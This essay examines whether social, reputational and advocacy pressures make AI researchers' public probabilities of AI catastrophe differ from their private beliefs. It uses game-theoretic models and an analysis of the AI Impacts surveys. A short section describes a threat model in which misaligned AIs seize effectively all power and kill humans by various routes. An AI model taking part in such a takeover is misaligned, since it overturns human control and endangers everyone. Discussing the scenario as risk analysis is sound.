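# Do advocacy pressures distort researchers' publicly stated probabilities of AI catastrophe?

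## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from near zero to above 90%, and many researchers state theirs publicly. Critics on both sides suspect these public figures are inaccurate. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, thinks people who understand the danger talk it down to seem sensible. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he calls much of their communication cowardly. The science writer Philip Ball suspects exaggeration instead. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he describes extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The question is whether advocacy pressures in either direction distort the probabilities researchers state, and by how much.

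In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) sorts accusations of exaggeration by motive. Companies might want to make their products seem more capable, draw attention away from nearer harms, or bring on rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander rejects all of these, partly because leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote. That is a good reply to the charge that the fear is fake, but a sincerely frightened person can still state a higher probability than they believe.

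### Belief and report

Nobody can arrive at these probabilities by counting, as there is no record of earlier civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves. They are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief: how confident a particular person is. The classic way to put a number on such a thing goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets it out in terms of bets. Your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone 10% confident of rain would pay 10p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and would sell the same ticket for 10p. (Strictly, the prices should be in units of utility, because a pound matters more to a pauper than to a billionaire.)

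Someone who bets using probabilities that break the rules of probability is exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A coherent person, whose probabilities follow the rules, therefore cannot think extinction by AI more likely than extinction from all causes. But the rules require little beyond consistency among one person's probabilities, so a researcher who says 1% and another who says 90% can both be coherent.

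Bets are also poorly suited to measuring belief in AI catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may have reason to misrepresent their opinions when they bet, and that some bets pay out only when the winnings have lost their value. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers can still define probability in terms of bets by using the price a person would regard as fair, with no money changing hands, but outsiders then have little more than the person's word. The stated probability, meaning the number a person reports, therefore needs to be distinguished from the number they believe.

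Researchers' behaviour offers a rough check on the probabilities they state. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in equity. His refusal is hard to explain if he was feigning concern, but it is equally hard to infer a specific probability from it, since a person who believed 30% might well have done the same.

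Another possible check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them happens. A single forecast of extinction can't be scored this way, so the most anyone can do is look at the forecaster's record on other questions. Even there, calibration is only part of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite the philosopher James Joyce's point that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that puts higher numbers on every truth and lower numbers on every falsehood. Suppose it rains on two days out of four. A forecaster who says 50% each morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who says 80% on the wet days and 20% on the dry ones is closer to the truth every day, but he is not perfectly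 calibrated, because it rained on all of his 80% days.

A stated probability can be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered view, a distinction Michael Aird explains in *Independent impressions* (2021). Your independent impression is what you would believe if you gave no weight to the mere fact that other people disagree with you, though you may use their reasons where you know them. Your all-things-considered view also gives weight to what other people believe, depending on how trustworthy each one seems. If a researcher's own reasoning leads her to 40%, her respected colleagues are around 10%, and she gives their view the same weight as her own, she ends up at 25%. She can honestly report either 40% or 25%, and Aird asks people to make clear which one they are giving. He worries about information cascades, where people adopt each other's conclusions and pass them on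 as if they had reached them alone, until the whole group is more certain than its evidence warrants. He recommends using the all-things-considered view for actual decisions. One commenter doubted that anybody can keep the two apart for long, which seems fair.

### The outcome, the date and the condition

Most publicly stated probabilities that AI will lead to catastrophe are called p(doom), an informal term that began on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI risk, and reached newspapers in 2023. People who state a p(doom) often don't define the outcome or give a date. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that people use the term for "completely different questions" and so talk past each other.

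A stated probability of AI catastrophe depends on which outcome it refers to. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, which people might live through in reasonable comfort. Some survey questions combine these outcomes. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts repeatedly runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, has asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent's answer to that question should be at least as high as their answer about extinction alone. Even one person's figures can vary widely with the outcome. In spring 2023, the press picked up a remark about a "50/50 chance of doom" by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is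 the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend). In a blog post that April, he gave about 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for an AI takeover.

When people repeat a stated probability, they are more likely to get the date wrong than the outcome. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took the remark for a gaffe or for "fear marketing". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger exactly but a few lines later restates his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Shendruk may have taken the date from Jacob Coxon, the departing colleague whom Hubinger was backing, who had written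 of "the end of the decade". The change matters quite a lot because, if the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% total would imply only about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as the systems improve.

A stated probability of catastrophe may be conditional on how AI is developed. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions" from the overall probability of doom. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 70% if companies press ahead with today's methods and at 10% if they go slowly and carefully, and thinks the two courses equally likely. Her overall figure is 40%. She could sincerely state all three numbers, and a campaigner could quote the 70% while a company spokesman quotes the 10%.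 One reply to the post warned that a listener could mistake an answer to the conditional question for a forecast of what will happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and probably the best-known pessimist in the field, dislikes p(doom) for related reasons. He wants any such number to depend on what people do, and he notes that two people who give the same figure may have wildly different ideas of how the disaster would happen. He adds that most people who state a number have no training in calibration, and that it serves socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. His critics were not sure that this is any clearer, since it leaves open whose policy is meant and how low the risk must fall before extinction counts as prevented. Others saw no problem with asking for the probability of an AI takeover, provided that the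 question names only that event.

### One set of beliefs, two headlines

In a discussion beneath a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave his probability of AI *takeover* in that period, which was about 35%. For what would follow a takeover, he said he mostly agreed with an estimate by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

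In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs, meaning ones that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seizing effectively all power by means other than honest trade with humans. If that happens, he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%, which he reaches by adding up three routes. AIs might wipe people out as a by-product of vast industrial expansion (about 15%), they might want people dead (about 4%), or the takeover itself might kill everyone (about 5%). He keeps the first figure low because he thinks keeping humans alive would take almost none of the AIs' resources, so even a tiny motive to do it would usually be enough. He also expects a takeover to kill around half of the people now living, counting partial disasters as well as extinction.

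Multiply through, taking "mostly agree" as agreement:

- takeover within ten years: about 35%
- takeover, followed by human extinction: 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%
- expected share of people now living whom a takeover kills: 0.35 × 0.5, or about 17%

An editor could headline the same interview with Shlegeris "one in three" or "less than one in ten" without misquoting him. The first figure makes him look three times as worried as Hubinger, whose figure is 10%, and the second makes him look slightly less worried. The 9% can also include extinctions after the decade ends, because the ten-year limit applies only to the takeover and Greenblatt counts any extinction it causes within 300 years. The chance that everybody is dead within the decade, which is what the reader wants to know, must therefore be lower than 9% on this route unless every such extinction also happens within the decade.

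How far the two headlines diverge depends on whether the AIs would care about humans even a little, which is disputed. Greenblatt guessed about 85% for some such small motive, but one reader of Greenblatt's notes could not honestly give it more than 10 to 15%. Somebody who agrees with that reader might put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 90%. The same 35% chance of takeover would then imply about a 32% chance of extinction, so the two headlines would differ little.

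### Four ways for public and private figures to differ

Shading means reporting a number higher or lower than one's belief because of how others are expected to react. In *intentional overestimating concern*, the LessWrong user thebigmuscle gave an example in which you believe 10%, your friend believes 1%, and you say 20% in the hope of moving your friend towards 10%. Kokotajlo replied that the friend has the same reason to say 0.1%, and that the pressure at his own workplace was towards numbers lower than his. Shading certainly occurs, since one participant in the thread *When people ask for your P(doom), do you give them your inside view or your betting odds?* admitted to giving, much of the time, a "signaling answer" that was neither a true estimate nor a bet he could make. One admission doesn't show how common the habit is. A related practice is message discipline, which means keeping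 to an agreed public message and leaving out what might weaken it. It can mislead an audience without a single false number, for instance when a campaigner never mentions a probability that sounds too low or too outlandish.

Publicly stated probabilities can differ from what researchers believe on average even if everyone is honest, because some researchers are more likely to speak publicly than others. Suppose that half of a hundred researchers put the probability at 2% and half at 30%, for an average of 16%. If five from the first group and thirty from the second talk to journalists, and all tell the truth, the average public figure is 26%. Surveys have a similar problem called non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. The February 2026 survey, whose median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, drew on people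 attending a summit about existential risk, and few people who think the risk is negligible go to such summits.

Like the definitions of outcome, date and condition, the format of the answer affects the probability people state, at least if they are unused to small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was about six orders of magnitude lower. The format presumably affects researchers less, but it may still affect them.

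Deference to others is the easiest of the four to mistake for shading. Yudkowsky has complained that people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, soften their warnings for the sake of "polite company". In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy replied that his inside view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His all-things-considered view, which took in reference classes (groups of comparable cases) and deferred in part to the many others who think about the topic, was more agnostic. He attributed his difference with Yudkowsky mostly to disagreement over how confident anyone can reasonably be about the effects of poorly understood future technologies, and less to social effects on what people say. Someone who did shade could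 give the same explanation, so we can't rely on his word alone. But he published the blunter view along with the milder one, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide it.

### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effect of speaking in public, an experimenter would have to decide at random which researchers' answers appear under their names. She would first recruit the researchers and set one question for all of them, specifying the outcome, the date, the condition, and whether she wanted independent impressions or all-things-considered views. She would then tell one half that their answers would be attributed to them by name, and promise the other half anonymity that they had good reason to believe in. Because both halves come from one pool and answer the same question, a difference between them beyond what chance would produce could not come from selection, wording or a general habit of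 deference.

An experimenter could also ask each person the question twice, once named and once anonymously, in random order. This needs fewer people than splitting them into a named half and an anonymous half, but they may remember their first answer and stick to it. The February 2026 survey published 59 responses, and its answers had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much spread, an experimenter using separate halves would need about 370 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five points.

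Two problems remain even then. Some people will drop out when they learn that their names will appear, which reintroduces selection bias, so she has to report how many left each half and estimate how much their missing answers could matter. The averages may also match while individuals shade their answers in opposite directions, as when an academic lowers a number for colleagues and a campaigner raises one for senators. To check for this, she would need to record each person's job and intended audience beforehand and compare the groups separately. She would still measure only the effect of being named, and anonymous answers can be shaded too, because a respondent who knows that newspapers will quote the survey's average has a reason to push it up or down.

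## Why a researcher might report a number they do not hold

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some revolutions surprise everybody yet look inevitable in hindsight. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference other than the one you hold. People who dislike a government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence keeps it looking weak.

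In Kuran's model a person decides what to say by weighing reputation against integrity. He gains reputation by backing a camp, and gains more the more supporters it already has. He loses integrity with every step away from the position he would take in a secret ballot. He ignores the effect of his own words on the outcome, since one voice in a whole country counts for almost nothing. (A famous AI researcher has less reason to ignore it.)

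This can produce a bandwagon. Suppose ten researchers privately think AI is very dangerous. The two boldest will each say so only if one colleague already has. The next needs two colleagues, the one after that three, and so on up to the most timid, who needs nine. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody speaks. If the boldest then decides to speak alone, the other nine follow, although their beliefs are the same and they are no bolder than before. Public warnings and public reassurances about AI could both multiply this way without any new evidence.

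In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) applied the idea to beliefs about danger and called the result knowledge falsification. An official who thinks a waste spill is harmless may overstate the danger before anyone has pressured her, as "reputational insurance" in case the public later decides that the spill was harmful. A researcher who thinks extinction by AI is practically impossible could say 5% for the same reason. The pressures may also differ between audiences. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and plays it up to reporters, so that neither audience hears what she thinks. Activists can change these pressures by praising people who express one view and shaming people who express the other, though Kuran and Sunstein add that such campaigns often do good by getting neglected problems discussed.

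### A formula for shading

Kuran's trade-off is easy to turn into a formula. Suppose a researcher believes the probability is *p*, and the number that would sound most respectable to her audience is *m*. She picks the number she reports, *r*, to minimise

(r − p)² + λ(r − m)²

The left-hand term is the cost of misreporting her belief and the right-hand term is the cost of sounding odd. The weight λ is how much she minds sounding odd compared with misreporting. Because of the squares, small departures cost little and large ones cost a lot. Setting the derivative to zero gives (r − p) + λ(r − m) = 0, and so

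r = (p + λm)/(1 + λ)

If the respectable number is 10% and λ is 1, a researcher who believes 40% reports 25%, and one who believes 2% reports 6%. The gap between them shrinks from 38 points to 19. The pull toward the respectable number always divides such gaps by 1 + λ, because it lowers estimates above that number and raises those below it.

Shading can make the field sound either calmer or more alarmed than it is. The average report differs from the average belief by λ/(1 + λ) times the difference between the respectable number, *m*, and the average belief, so shading lowers the average only if *m* is below the average belief. It lowers the average for the two researchers discussed earlier, from 21% in private to 15.5% in public. It raises the average in a group of four where three believe 2% and one believes 18%. Their average belief is 6%, but they report 6%, 6%, 6% and 14%, which averages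 8%. If *m* is the average of everyone's reports and everyone gives respectability the same weight, shading doesn't change the average.

The narrowing depends on everyone facing the same respectable number. Kuran's own model has two camps, and a person who stands between them gets no reputational reward from either, so people pick a side. Suppose the respectable number is 1% among sceptical AI researchers and 50% among pessimistic ones. With λ at 1, a sceptic who believes 15% reports 8% and a pessimist who believes 30% reports 40%, which widens the gap between them from 15 points to 32.

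Whether people think in percentage points matters less, because the pattern is the same if the researcher measures her distances in log-odds. That scale treats the step from 1% to 2% as a large one, and on it beliefs of 40% and 2% become reports of about 21% and 4.5%.

The researcher in the earlier example also arrived at 25% by honestly deferring to colleagues who put the probability at 10%. The arithmetic is the same for shading and deference, so nobody can tell from the number whether she believes it.

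### Why an unusual number costs reputation

The formula assumes that sounding odd harms the speaker. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows how this harm can arise even for an adviser who has no vanity and has the same goals as her listener.

In his model an adviser gets an imperfect hint about the state of the world and passes a message to an official, who acts on it. The official later sees the truth and revises his opinion of her. He can't rule out that she is biased and would push for the same decision whatever her hint had been. Apply this to warnings about a danger, with a zealot as the biased adviser. Suppose the official starts out 80% sure that she is honest, that hints are right 75% of the time, that honest advisers report theirs truthfully, and that zealots always warn. By Bayes' rule:

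- If she warns and the danger turns out to be real, his trust in her falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.
- If she warns and it turns out not to be real, his trust falls to 50%.
- If she reassures him, his trust rises to 100%, even if she turns out to be wrong, because a zealot would never have reassured him.

A correct warning leaves an adviser with less credibility than a mistaken reassurance, so if she wants the official to listen next year, she has a reason to withhold this year's warning. Morris proves that when future advice matters enough compared with today's, the official learns nothing from today's advice. He knows that honest advisers are holding warnings back, so he can't rely on reassurance either. Because he allows for this, his decisions are not biased on average, but he makes them with less information.

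Morris also identifies benefits: a zealot who cares about her reputation sometimes tones down her advice, and the official learns something about whom to trust. So a norm against alarming numbers might improve the public's information if the field contained many zealots, but worsen it if there were few.

Morris's result applies when an adviser cannot prove what she knows. A researcher can show others a laboratory result, but the step from that result to a 40% chance of catastrophe is judgement, and she can't prove she made it in good faith. Which numbers are suspect depends on the listener. In a computer science department, colleagues may think someone who says 40% is a crank. At an organisation founded to prevent AI catastrophe, they may suspect someone who says 1% of making excuses for the industry. If listeners suspect bias in both directions, and speakers can choose among many messages,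 Morris expects the messages to cluster in the middle, much as the shading formula implies. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, study the opposite behaviour, which they observe "often from professionals and experts".

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

A researcher may also want to look clever. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who care only about seeming talented. Everyone shares a starting estimate, each forecaster also has some private evidence, and the honest forecast is a weighted average of the two.

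Suppose the shared estimate is 10, a forecaster's private evidence alone points to 70, and the two deserve equal weight, so her honest forecast is 40. An observer who takes that forecast at face value can infer that her evidence pointed to 70. He will judge her talent by how close her evidence was to the outcome, which she expects to be around 40. She would therefore rather he thought her evidence had pointed to 40, and she can make him think so by forecasting 25. Observers who understand this incentive stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecasts are then no longer biased towards the shared estimate, but they become vague. In one of their equilibria, a forecaster conveys only whether her evidence was above or below the shared estimate.

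A contest has the opposite effect. If the prize goes to whoever comes closest, a forecaster does best to move away from the shared estimate, because her rivals forecast close to it and she would have to split the prize with them. In a large contest with the same numbers, she would forecast about 47.

Both results assume that people eventually observe the outcome, as they do with economic growth. No one will ever observe the "true" probability of AI catastrophe, and if the catastrophe happens, no one will be rewarded for predicting it. Forecasters had a reason to stay close to the shared estimate only because their forecasts would later be compared with the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a different incentive when there is no such comparison. Well-informed people move further from the shared estimate than badly informed people do, so on this account a researcher can look well informed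 by exaggerating in either direction, to 95% or to 0.01%. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the same exaggeration from forecasters who know their own ability well.

Adding a date somewhat reduces the incentive to exaggerate, because a researcher who says 90% by 2030 will have to explain that figure if no catastrophe has happened by 2031. A researcher who gives no date never faces that deadline. If researchers want to avoid looking foolish, undated figures should be more extreme than dated ones, by more than the extra time would justify.

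### The wish to alarm

Campaigners care what their listeners do. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed sender whose interests differ from those of the person she is advising. Game theorists call her messages cheap talk because she loses nothing by sending them and nobody can check them. The sender ends up revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges are narrower when the two parties' interests are closer.

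In a simple example, an official sets the strictness of a rule, from 0 to 100, to match a researcher's probability. Before he hears from her, he thinks every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. She wants the rule to be ten points stricter than he would choose. If he believed her exact figures, she would add ten to them, so he can't believe them. The most she can convey is whether her probability is below or above 30%. He sets the rule at 15 if she says "low" and at 65 if she says "high". A researcher at exactly 30% wants a rule at 40, which is equally far from both, so anyone above 30% prefers to say "high" and anyone below it prefers to say "low". If she wanted the rule only one point stricter than he does, she could convey which of up to seven ranges her probability falls in, but if she wanted it 25 points stricter, she could convey nothing. So when one known campaigner says 60% and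 another says 90%, the difference may mean very little.

Most people dislike lying or fear getting caught. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Nearly every speaker in his model still exaggerates, and the listeners expect it. Suppose a researcher wants people to end up ten points more worried than she is, and minds lying as much as missing that target (with both penalties squared, as in the shading formula). If listeners take her at her word, she adds 5 points. Once they learn to subtract 5, she adds 7.5. When they subtract 7.5, she adds 8.75, and this continues until both settle at 10. A researcher who believes 20% now says 30%, and her listeners subtract 10 and believe 20%. She gains nothing by exaggerating, but if she went back to saying 20%, they would believe 10%.

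The discount also affects researchers who don't want to mislead anyone. If listeners subtract ten points from every warning, a researcher who believes 20% and only wants them to believe the same will say 25%, given the same dislike of lying, to bring them closer to her view. If speakers minded lying half as much, the discount would settle at 20 points instead of 10. There is no room to exaggerate at the top of the scale, so in Kartik's model the speakers who believe the highest probabilities give the same answers, and listeners can't tell them apart.

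In Kartik's model, listeners are not fooled on average because they know how much to subtract from an exaggerated claim. Real listeners disagree about how much to subtract. Kuran and Sunstein note that most people discount reassuring data from a chemical industry spokesman, and may even grow more suspicious on hearing it, while others think environmental lobbies exist to create needless scares. If a researcher who believes 20% says 30%, a trusting reader will be too worried, and a suspicious reader may subtract too much and not be worried enough. Journalists who average published figures do not adjust them for exaggeration.

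Researchers may have several of these motives at once. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) puts reputation, contests and bias into a single framework. If a researcher wants both to alarm the public and to keep her colleagues' respect, the two motives might roughly cancel, leading her to report a number close to her belief for reasons other than honesty.

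### Careers and funding

Critics of the AI safety field often suspect a simpler motive. On this view, people who work on preventing a catastrophe have a high *m* in the formula because their jobs, grants and standing depend on others thinking the catastrophe likely.

Defenders reply that an ambitious person could hardly choose a worse field for gaining wealth or fame. Many of its researchers have skills that are in demand elsewhere, so they would find work if the field disappeared. Incentives could also lead people to understate the risk, since AI developers profit when the public is calm. A critic could just as easily accuse anyone who studies nuclear war or climate change of exaggerating for personal gain.

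Taking a large pay cut to work on AI safety is good evidence that a researcher didn't enter the field for money, but he still wants his grant renewed and his colleagues' respect. Status seems a more plausible temptation for him than salary. But he probably only needs to state a probability above some threshold. A funder who thinks a 5% chance of extinction is worth spending money on has little reason to pay more for 30%. If so, the researchers with the most to gain from inflating their numbers are those who privately believe about 1%, and funding does little to explain why anybody says 90%.

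Money can also affect the stated probabilities without anyone misreporting what they believe. People who think the risk is negligible seldom take jobs reducing it, and a researcher may talk himself into a belief that his salary depends on. Forecasters in the comparison group who became convinced that the danger was serious may also have left to work on AI safety, which would lower the average estimate among those who remained.

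### Telling the motives apart

A researcher could separate these motives by varying whether respondents' names appear and whether anyone will publish the results, even as an average. Each motive should change the reported probabilities in a different way.

| Motive | If names appear | If nobody will publish even an anonymous average |
|---|---|---|
| Respectability, with one accepted number | Answers bunch around that number | Little change |
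| Respectability, with two camps | Answers split further apart | Little change |
| Looking better informed than others | Answers move away from the consensus in both directions | Little change |
| Wish to alarm | Answers may rise, if a known name carries weight | Answers fall |
| Honest deference, or beliefs that suit one's career | No change | No change |

Promising researchers anonymity doesn't remove every motive to report a number they don't hold. Ottaviani and Sørensen propose comparing anonymous with named forecasts, but they note evidence that economic forecasters face similar incentives in both.

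If the same people answer with and without their names, the shading formula predicts that a graph of named answers against anonymous ones should form a line with slope 1/(1 + λ), passing through the point where both answers equal *m*. An experimenter could use the line to work out both the respectable number and the weight people give it. With the earlier numbers, the slope is one half and both answers equal 10% at that point. Chance can produce a similar slope, because someone whose anonymous answer was unusually high that day will tend to give a lower one next time, named or not. It is safer to compare the spread of the two sets of answers, because shading should narrow the spread of the named answers, while random variation should widen both about equally.

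Timing can help to identify a bandwagon. Suppose the probabilities researchers give under their own names rise soon after a prominent researcher speaks out. If anonymous estimates stay the same, researchers are probably now willing to say publicly what they already thought. If anonymous estimates rise too, researchers have changed their minds, perhaps by copying one another.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe a test that uses forecasts whose outcomes are later known, so it doesn't require anonymous answers. If a forecaster is honest, her number should not predict the direction of her error. If forecasters exaggerate, forecasts above the shared estimate will turn out too high on average and those below it too low. If they move their numbers towards the shared estimate, the pattern will reverse. For AI researchers, the test could use forecasts of benchmark scores or the dates of new capabilities.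 A habit of exaggerating these would be only a weak reason to distrust a researcher's p(doom), since a benchmark forecast is much less likely than a p(doom) to alarm a senator or offend a colleague.

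## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run ESPAI, its survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, four times since 2016. The latest published wave, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 wave is a better baseline because it had 2,778 respondents and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes its methods and results in detail. Its weakness is that people answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

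### How AI Impacts found its respondents

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

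AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also tested payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everybody $50. Payment helps reduce bias because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer.

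These respondents know how AI works, but few have studied its dangers. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the results, one critic doubted that so broad a group could all be experts. Another participant replied that AI Impacts meant to survey machine learning researchers and had never claimed that they knew much about risk in particular.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to random subsets of respondents, which is why those questions have fewer answers. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so some readers were wrong to take the smaller numbers as a sign that people had skipped the awkward questions.

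### The extinction questions

AI Impacts raised extinction in two parts of its survey. It first asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Later, it gave each respondent one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the date, as the table shows.

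| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" that outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" that outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" that outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| A long-run impact that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

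The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the question that specified no date or particular cause.

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so of the two undated questions, the one about control should have produced lower answers, but its median was twice as high. Much of this inconsistency probably comes from rounding. People like to answer 5% or 10%, and presumably few choose 7%. The median is 5% when 47% of respondents answer at least 10%, and 10% when 51% do, so a four-point difference in that share was enough to double it. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a difference roughly one time in ten. If the median moves from 5% to 10% in a later wave, that could likewise reflect only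 a small change in the answers.

Adding the hundred-year limit lowered the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% from 47% to 41%. In the LessWrong thread *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, one commenter thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

The discrepancy is bigger in the means. On the question about long-run impact, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes 9% on average, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. A random half of the same respondents answered the extinction question, so the gap can't come from who took part. The 9% ought to be the higher figure, because the long-run question assumes that machines will surpass people at everything, which should raise the risk, and because permanent disempowerment would seem to belong among the extremely bad outcomes. The same commenter pointed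 out that the answers would be consistent if some respondents thought disempowerment was good. Perhaps having to make five numbers add up to 100 also forces people to leave room for ordinary futures.

Whatever the cause, changing the question moved the average by seven points among respondents from the same pool, all promised anonymity. Wording alone could therefore explain a gap of that size between a researcher's public estimate and an anonymous average.

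Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. It asked others how likely this was within fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

### Whether worried researchers answered more often

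Early in 2024 several researchers complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the results of the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't reply to the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the people who did reply were more junior or keen to have their voices heard, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to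 the group's funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism.

Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so Mitchell's worry about junior respondents doesn't matter much. Dietterich's refusal is more troubling, because if sceptics open the survey, dislike what they see and leave, the remaining answers will be too high, however vague the invitation was.

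Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered this kind of criticism in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025. She says that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be weird to spend about $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias while feeling obliged to introduce bias for the funders' sake.

She has several pieces of evidence about who responds. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the final page. Even if the 5% who left, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question, were the least worried people in the sample, the median would still be 5%. In 2022 she sent invitations under various combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford's and MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social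 impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly that share at most came from the AI safety field.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. So the headline figure did not come from AI safety enthusiasts hurrying to fill in the survey.

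However, excluding the enthusiasts doesn't account for the people who refused to take part. A researcher who finds the whole subject silly has probably thought very little about it, and may be the least likely to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about it. Among researchers who had thought little about the subject, the sample includes only those who were willing to answer.

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. On the question about long-run impact, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest (17.4% compared with 12.6%), the true share would be about half, and with any larger difference the true median would be below 5%. Grace's evidence doesn't rule out a difference that small. AI Impacts also counted 492 people who opened the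 survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have said less than 5%, including them would lower the 58% to 49%. But most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to AI risk, since they could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned extinction.

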